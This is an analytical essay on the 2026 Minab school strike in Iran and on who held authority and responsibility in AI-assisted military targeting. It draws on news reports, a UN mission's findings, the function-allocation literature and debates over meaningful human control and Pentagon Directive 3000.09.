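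On 28 February 2026 Tomahawk missiles struck the school. The legal journal Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. News organizations citing Iranian state media have reported death tolls from 168 to 182. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

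In September a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, says the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story in AsiaOne, adds that the mission found no sign of military use. The mission judged that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

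The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The mission's chair told the Human Rights Council that the mission had no access to Iran (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). It interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, most of which seems to concern Iran's repression of protesters. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court would need to convict. But satellite images independently support the central facts about the building.

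### The account from unnamed officials

Most of what is publicly known about why the military aimed at a school comes from anonymous officials. They say an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Others later reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

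Central Command then created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the CNN story in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached the command, according to the New York Times story in The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

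The most serious charge comes from CNN's sources, who say that senior commanders bypassed alerts that the intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency" at the start of the war. Cohen repeats this in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Harici, a Turkish outlet relaying CNN's report, adds that a target could enter the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

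Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon review followed in September. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes it as a chain of failures, including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. At least some analysts had noticed the site's civilian features, but nobody had entered them in the main database.

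These reports agree about the outdated record, and the satellite images make it plausible. But the reports are not fully independent, because different reporters may have spoken to the same officials. The claim about ignored warnings needs more caution, since intelligence officers and commanders would each have reason to blame the other.

According to AsiaOne, the UN mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true if the old label made a false report about the commander easier to believe. But the two problems need different fixes, because correcting the database would not have verified where the commander was.

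Maven's role in the school strike is less clear than many headlines suggest. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the software to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. Neither claim shows that software proposed the school, and an old entry on a target list could have led to the strike without any AI.

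### Two explanations of the strike

Minab resembles the grain warehouse case, with two differences. The warehouse looked the same from above after the army left, but the school had gained a wall and a playground. The officer in the warehouse case never saw how old the folder was, but at Minab, if CNN's sources are right, commanders received a warning and went ahead.

Someone who compares the abilities of people and machines would say that the database worked as it should, returning what people had put into it, and that people failed at judgment, which the Fitts list assigns to them. They would add that software could have checked the thousands of old entries against new images and listed every target where a wall or a playground had appeared since the last review. That work is repetitive and involves matching patterns, which suits a machine.

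The joint cognitive systems explanation starts in 2019. An analyst had already seen correctly what was there, so better perception would not have helped unless the findings could reach the database. A designer in this tradition would have made a doubt recorded in any analyst's tool hold back the target everywhere. The designer would also attribute the ignored warnings partly to tempo, as Woods's law of stretched systems predicts, because commanders wanted many targets at once.

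For 2019, the joint cognitive systems explanation is clearly better, because the failure was in a connection rather than in anyone's ability. The warnings fit it less well. Its usual advice is to show people more, but the commanders had apparently been shown enough, and the warning could not stop them. The database seems to have had an alert that a senior officer could override, which falls between a silent display and a hard stop on the scale in Jalaeian and colleagues' display rules.

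The joint approach would also cover what happened afterwards, because a targeting staff has to learn from its errors. Strike assessment normally has three stages. Cohen reports that staff completed two within a week and that these pointed to US responsibility. The third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Central Command had also restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while it was still striking Iran. A US official told Cohen that the Pentagon's own investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Even so, the officers choosing new targets were not allowed to see the lessons and so could not use them.

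### Does another machine check help?

Central Command has since changed its procedures. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a Yeshiva World article that draws on Bloomberg, describes the changes in the most detail. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the authoritative databases. The military has also added more open-source information and tightened its reviews of planned targets.

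Using open-source information is probably the most valuable change, because a school's website or a street photograph could contradict an old entry. The flags are less certain to help, because their value depends on what people do with them.

Suppose a force has 1,000 targets, 20 of them with outdated entries. Before the new check, officers look at every entry and catch half of the outdated ones, so 10 remain. The software then flags 16 of the 20, and the officers stop looking at anything it hasn't flagged. If they act on a share *a* of the correct flags, the number of outdated targets left is

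20 − 16*a*.

If they act on every flag, only 4 remain. If they act on a quarter of the flags, 16 remain, which is worse than before they had the software. The break-even point is *a* = 62.5 percent. False alarms make it harder to stay above that rate. If the software also flags 5 percent of the 980 sound entries, it raises 49 false alarms, and three flags in four are wrong. Officers in a hurry may soon start dismissing flags, as commanders reportedly did in February.

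The check therefore makes the force rely less on old imagery and more on officers to act on flags and keep examining unflagged targets. It only partly closes the gap from 2019, because somebody still has to edit the official entry after an analyst confirms a flag.

Letting Maven edit the databases would close that gap, but a wrong edit would spread to every system that copies them. A better arrangement would let the software suspend an entry and require a person to correct or restore it within a fixed time. The Yeshiva World's account gives no figures for how many outdated entries the new checks have found, so it is too early to say how well they work.

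### Could the joint diagnosis explain anything?

The joint explanation fits all three cases, perhaps too easily. The Patriot crew had too little contact with headquarters, the commander at Barisha may have had too little footage, and the analyst at Minab had no route to the database. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a message that nobody sent. If the Patriot crew had been in full contact and fired anyway, an investigator could have blamed information overload.

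Many of the other targets in Iran probably came from the same database, so the same weak connections were presumably present in strikes that hit what they were meant to hit. "Poor coordination" therefore doesn't explain why this strike went wrong when most of the others apparently did not.

A narrower diagnosis, that analysts knew about errors in the database but had no working way to get them corrected, is more convincing. An audit could test this by finding sites that had changed from military to civilian use and that analysts had flagged elsewhere, then checking how many were still wrong in the main database. If many were, the missing connection was a real cause, and it could have led to other accidents like Minab. If nearly all had been corrected by other routes, the error at the school was more of an individual oversight, and connecting the tools would prevent little. The public evidence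 on Barisha doesn't allow such a test, so the diagnosis is only plausible there.

### A plain rule

A much simpler remedy would be to require a person to check every record against recent evidence before a strike. At 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour day for 42 analysts. Checking all 13,000 targets of the first month would take about 18 analysts a day. A military whose targeting cell had more than 2,000 people in 2003 could spare that many, and planners could have done much of the work before the war.

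A recent image would have shown the playground, so a rule requiring planners to check one would very probably have saved the school if they had followed it. Writing that rule would not have required a theory of joint cognitive systems, and the legal requirement of precaution already supports it.

But the military apparently had something close to this rule. If the officials' account is right, the database prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, a senior officer had to approve each addition, and people had reviewed the building several times. The rule would have needed two more clauses. The first is a hard stop that prevents anyone, whatever their rank, from putting an unchecked building on the strike list. The military would lose few opportunities this way, because buildings don't move. The second is that whoever does the check must correct the official entry, not just leave a note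 in another tool. A designer who thinks in levels of automation could easily specify the first clause. The second connects two functions, and an interdependence table is a good way to find it.

The rule would not have helped in the other two cases. The vehicle at Barisha had no record to verify, and the Patriot crew had about a minute. The rule might have failed even at the grain warehouse, where a fresh satellite image would have given an analyst no reason to doubt the folder.

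## Matching authority over a strike with responsibility for it

If the aircraft hits the grain warehouse and kills the people inside, the obvious candidate for blame in an inquiry will be the targeting officer who approved the strike. Whether that would be fair depends on what the officer could have done to prevent it. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, two aerospace engineers who reviewed the research on function allocation, require designers to give whoever answers for an outcome the authority to affect it.

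In this literature, authority means the functions that an organization asks a person or machine to perform, and responsibility means the outcomes for which somebody must answer to an employer, a regulator or a court. The two are often separated in airline cockpits, where the crew remains responsible for a safe flight while the autopilot does much of the steering. Pritchett and her colleagues modeled several ways of dividing the cockpit work, counted the mismatches between authority and responsibility in each, and ran simulations to see which division gave the crew the least work. Both measures matter because a designer can remove a mismatch by making the pilots check everything the autopilot does, but then the automation saves them little effort.

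In *Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation*, Canellas and Haga (2015) applied this approach to weapons. They listed the functions of an attack and noted whether the operator or the weapon performs each one under the three classes of autonomous weapon in Pentagon policy and under two published definitions of meaningful human control. The decisive difference was control over engaging the target, which belongs to a person under the definitions and to the weapon under the Pentagon's classes. If either definition became law, all three classes would be illegal. The exercise is useful because it narrows a dispute over the phrase "meaningful human control" to the question of who controls one specific function.

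Canellas and Haga also want states to use such models, along with measures such as workload and the number of mismatches, when they review new weapons for legality. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, objected that the detail in a similar proposal may help engineers but is unnecessarily precise for a legal document. That is probably true of a treaty, but the reviewers of a particular weapon need to know which functions its operator performs to judge whether the operator could prevent an unlawful strike.

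### Who could have stopped the strike

Several people could have affected the strike on the warehouse, and each had different information and a different amount of time:

| Who | Power over the strike | What they knew | Time they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Sets the priorities, the limits and the number of proposals per shift | That depots matter; nothing about this building | The whole planning period |
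| Analyst who keeps the folder | Can correct the entry, but cannot stop a strike | The date of the last review | Seven years since the army left |
| Designers of the approval screen | Decide what the officer sees first | That records go out of date | Months before the war |
| Harm specialist | Can report a higher estimate | The folder's claim that no civilians are inside | Part of one shift |
| Targeting officer | Can refuse, delay or call off the strike | The trucks, the score, the label, the harm estimate and the aircraft | Under 12 minutes, plus the flight |
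| Pilot | Can break off the attack | The coordinates and the type of target | 18 minutes |

The officer has the most direct power over the strike but the least chance to use it well. Working out what the site is would take longer than the officer has, so following up on the old date would mean neglecting other proposals.

A simple count of mismatches could miss this. The force asks the officer to approve strikes, and the officer answers for approving them, so authority and responsibility seem to match. The mismatch appears only if the designer lists the outcome as "no civilian building is hit". That outcome depends on the identification, which the software made from a record somebody else keeps. The count therefore depends on how the designer words the outcomes, much as a Fitts list depends on how finely the designer divides the functions. It makes sense to word them as a court or a victim's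 family would.

A force can fix the mismatch in two ways. It can give the officer more means, such as the review date on the screen, fewer proposals and a way to send questions to an analyst, or it can shift responsibility toward the people who made the error likely, including the commander who wanted forty proposals a shift. In the Minab case, responsibility would also have to shift if unnamed officials are right that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

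Doing neither has consequences even if no court convicts anyone. An officer who honestly believed the information in the folder would probably not be guilty of a war crime, which generally requires some knowledge or awareness of the risk. But the strike might still end the officer's career without leading to any change in the screen.

### Reasons that do not depend on skill

Matching authority with responsibility doesn't by itself require a person to approve each strike. A commander could accept all the blame while letting the software strike every target it ranks highly. Anyone who objects to that arrangement needs another reason to keep a person in the decision.

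Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who work on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, describe three roles that people should keep. As a "fail-safe actor", a person catches mistakes that built-in safeguards miss. As an "accountability attractor", a person can answer for a violation of the law. As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes sure a moral agent, not a machine, decides to use force.

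The fail-safe role depends on skill. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to tests in which image classifiers mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes no person would make. They argue that even a machine with a better average record could make disastrous errors that a person would have avoided. This argument gets weaker as machine errors become rarer, and it fails where the person and the machine make the same error, as at the warehouse.

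The other two roles are different. A victim's family can demand an explanation from a commander, and a military court can punish one, but neither is possible with a detection model, however accurate it is. According to the argument from dignity, killing people without anyone having considered their lives treats them as objects, even if the target is lawful. This argument applies most clearly to weapons that seek out people and less clearly to a strike on a building. It also requires more than human approval, because an officer who approves a proposal after a glance at the screen has hardly considered the lives at stake.

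The law is another reason to match authority over a strike with responsibility for it. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) similarly requires the people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Commanders may use software to meet that duty, as they use maps and legal advice, but they remain responsible for meeting it.

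A Fitts list has no place for these reasons, because it assigns each function to whoever performs it better. Adding a row such as "can answer to a court" to the human column would not solve this. The row would not describe a performance that anyone could test, and it would not show which functions to reserve for people, since they may have to answer for detection and record-keeping too. The usual formula of "perception to machines, judgment to people" does not distinguish between keeping human approval because people judge better and keeping it because somebody must answer for the strike. Under the first reason, people should lose the approval once a model judges better, while under the second a better model changes nothing, although a new law on who is liable might.

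As machines improve, acting on these reasons means missing more military sites for each civilian site spared. Suppose a new model, tested on the earlier 900 military and 100 civilian sites, misses only 10 military sites and wrongly passes 2 civilian ones. A reviewer who still rejects 15 percent of the military nominations and catches one of the two errors would spare one civilian site and lose about 134 military ones. A commander whose *w*, the number of missed military sites as bad as one wrongly passed civilian site, is below 134 can't justify this reviewer by results. Somebody must still answer for the strikes, but the force now has a strong incentive to look for a way to arrange that without losing so many military sites.

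### Control before the attack

Like Schraagen, Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon through the limits they set before launch, even if nobody can guide or recall it afterwards. His example is an office thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels. The owner can adjust it only early in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is dangerous for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. In Wood's view, the thermostat was under the owner's control all along, and the owner failed by forgetting to plan for the visit.

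By the same reasoning, a commander who lets software strike any depot on the list, however old the entry, controls the strike on the warehouse and is responsible for it. This strongly supports Wood's view, because it puts the responsibility on someone who had the authority and the time to do better. A rule that excluded entries nobody had checked in the past year would have prevented the strike.

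But limits only help against problems somebody has foreseen. The most common ones restrict the type of target, the area and the hours, and a strike on the warehouse would have met all three. Wood also assumes that the forces involved are trying to obey the law. Neither Wood's argument nor Schraagen's scheme deals well with cases where attackers learn after launch that the target is civilian. Setting limits beforehand is therefore easier to defend for a weapon that flies for two minutes than for one that searches an area for hours.

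Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out a person's decision, from "will-offloading" systems, to which a person hands over the decision. Having a person in the loop does not determine which kind a system is. An officer who clicks through forty proposals may be handing over more of the decision than a commander who sends a radar-hunting weapon over an empty stretch of sea.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that overriding a machine at the last minute is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because people are then short of time and information. In his example, soldiers have a report linking a threat to a white van, and they have to judge any white van they see by its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro reasons that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier,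 engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model trained on many operations, he argues, a single tired soldier is unlikely to do better.

Santoro also thinks that commanders and political leaders, not soldiers in the field, should decide how many missed threats are worth one wrongly attacked van, and that engineers should build that figure into the system. In effect, he wants somebody to choose *w* openly before the fighting starts. This would help with accountability, because an inquiry could ask who chose the figure and why.

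Santoro's essay argues only against a last-minute override by an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". An analyst who has read the port's land registry has more information than the system, so the argument doesn't cover that case. The extreme time pressure in his example is also often the force's choice, since most buildings will still be there later. Santoro is right about an officer who has only the software's screen to go by, but the force set up the job that way and could change it.

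He wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, and to step in when they see one. This means monitoring for rare events over long periods, which Fitts's group and Bainbridge both expected people to do badly. They would also miss the warehouse, because one old folder among many sound ones would not change the pattern.

### What the standards leave open

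Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Much of the rest of the directive resembles Wood's approach. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intent, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before they enter service.

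Weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack by missiles or other objects don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify, although its operators clearly lack the means to supervise it well. The Department of Defense also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only proposes targets seems to fall outside the directive, even though it influences the decision more than the missile does.

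These provisions may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees a more basic gap in people's disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement matters because a weapon's category determines whether it needs the senior review.

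The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase about human judgment more specific in its defense bill for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would require supervision by operators, ways to intervene or stop the system, manual control if it fails, enough data to monitor it, and records of how it selected its targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the bill still doesn't describe what human judgment would look like. Both accounts are fair, because the bill specifies the equipment an operator needs but not how the operator should use it. Records of target selection would help an inquiry trace the warehouse error to the old folder, but they would help the officer only if somebody also put the date on the screen. In the summer of 2026 the bill still had to pass the full Congress,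 where Liang thought its prospects uncertain.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group, which in 2013 called for such control over "individual attacks". That wording suggests that a person should decide on each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons. They would require a high level of human control by default, because these weapons' behavior is hard to predict in a changing environment. Lower levels would be lawful only for weapons and uses that states had jointly agreed on, and only if people could still perform all three roles.

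They find missile defenses such as Israel's Iron Dome less troubling because these systems intercept incoming objects. The Harpy worries them more because one version can spend up to nine hours searching for a target while civilians come and go below. The requirements in the Pentagon's directive also vary by type of weapon and use, but the Pentagon wrote its own exceptions.

The three roles explain more about the warehouse case than the phrase "human control" does. The officer can't catch the error, so nobody fills the fail-safe role. The officer would certainly attract the blame, but had no means to avoid it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's framework is therefore stricter than a rule that somebody must click "approve", as long as whoever applies it checks each role instead of just counting the people involved.

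In the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 2025 draft of the working text uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of the earlier "meaningful human control". Wood attributes the change to some states finding the older term too political. The new phrase could cover both a commander who sets limits before launch and an officer who approves each strike, so states with opposite views on the division of work could accept it.

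On 21 November 2026 the member states agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether the rules will be binding. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties to the convention have to agree, which makes vague wording more likely. The talks are about weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, so a strike that an officer approved on a decision-support system would probably stay outside the rules, regardless of what the officer knew.

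### One approval and many decisions

Bode thinks that when people work with AI, a decision is often not made at one point, although the phrase "a person approves the strike" implies that it is. On her account, the ability to choose and act is distributed and arises from how people and systems interact, so nobody can find it by examining the person and the machine separately. In some arrangements people keep most of the real choice, and in others the machine's output largely determines the decision. She warns that a person who comes in only at the end may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision.

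The warehouse strike has many such points of decision. An engineer chose the detection model's training data. Somebody decided that a matching position was enough to attach the old label, and somebody else decided that the ranking would show the label without its date. The commander made depots a priority and set the pace. Together, these choices left the officer almost no reason to refuse the proposal when it arrived, but a rule that regulates only the officer's approval would not cover them.

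Bode points to life-cycle models of control, which cover the people involved in a system from research and testing through use to retirement. Such a model suits the warehouse case better than a single approval does, because it includes the designers and whoever maintains the records. But it also risks letting everyone blame someone else. If the choice comes from the interaction between people and software, a court may struggle to say who made it.

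Santoro's essay for the Modern War Institute offers a partial answer, which is to extend military law's existing distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to the people who design, buy, test and deploy AI systems. An analyst who had no reason to doubt the folder made an honest mistake. An engineer who knew from tests that officers never opened the folders, and left the date in them anyway, may have been negligent. A commander who raised the pace after a warning about old records is more culpable than either.

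This works only if the force records who made each of these choices. Someone has to sign for the cutoff, the screen layout, the age limit on records and the number of proposals per shift, and has to have the power to change what they signed for. Otherwise the inquiry may find only the officer's signature in the file.
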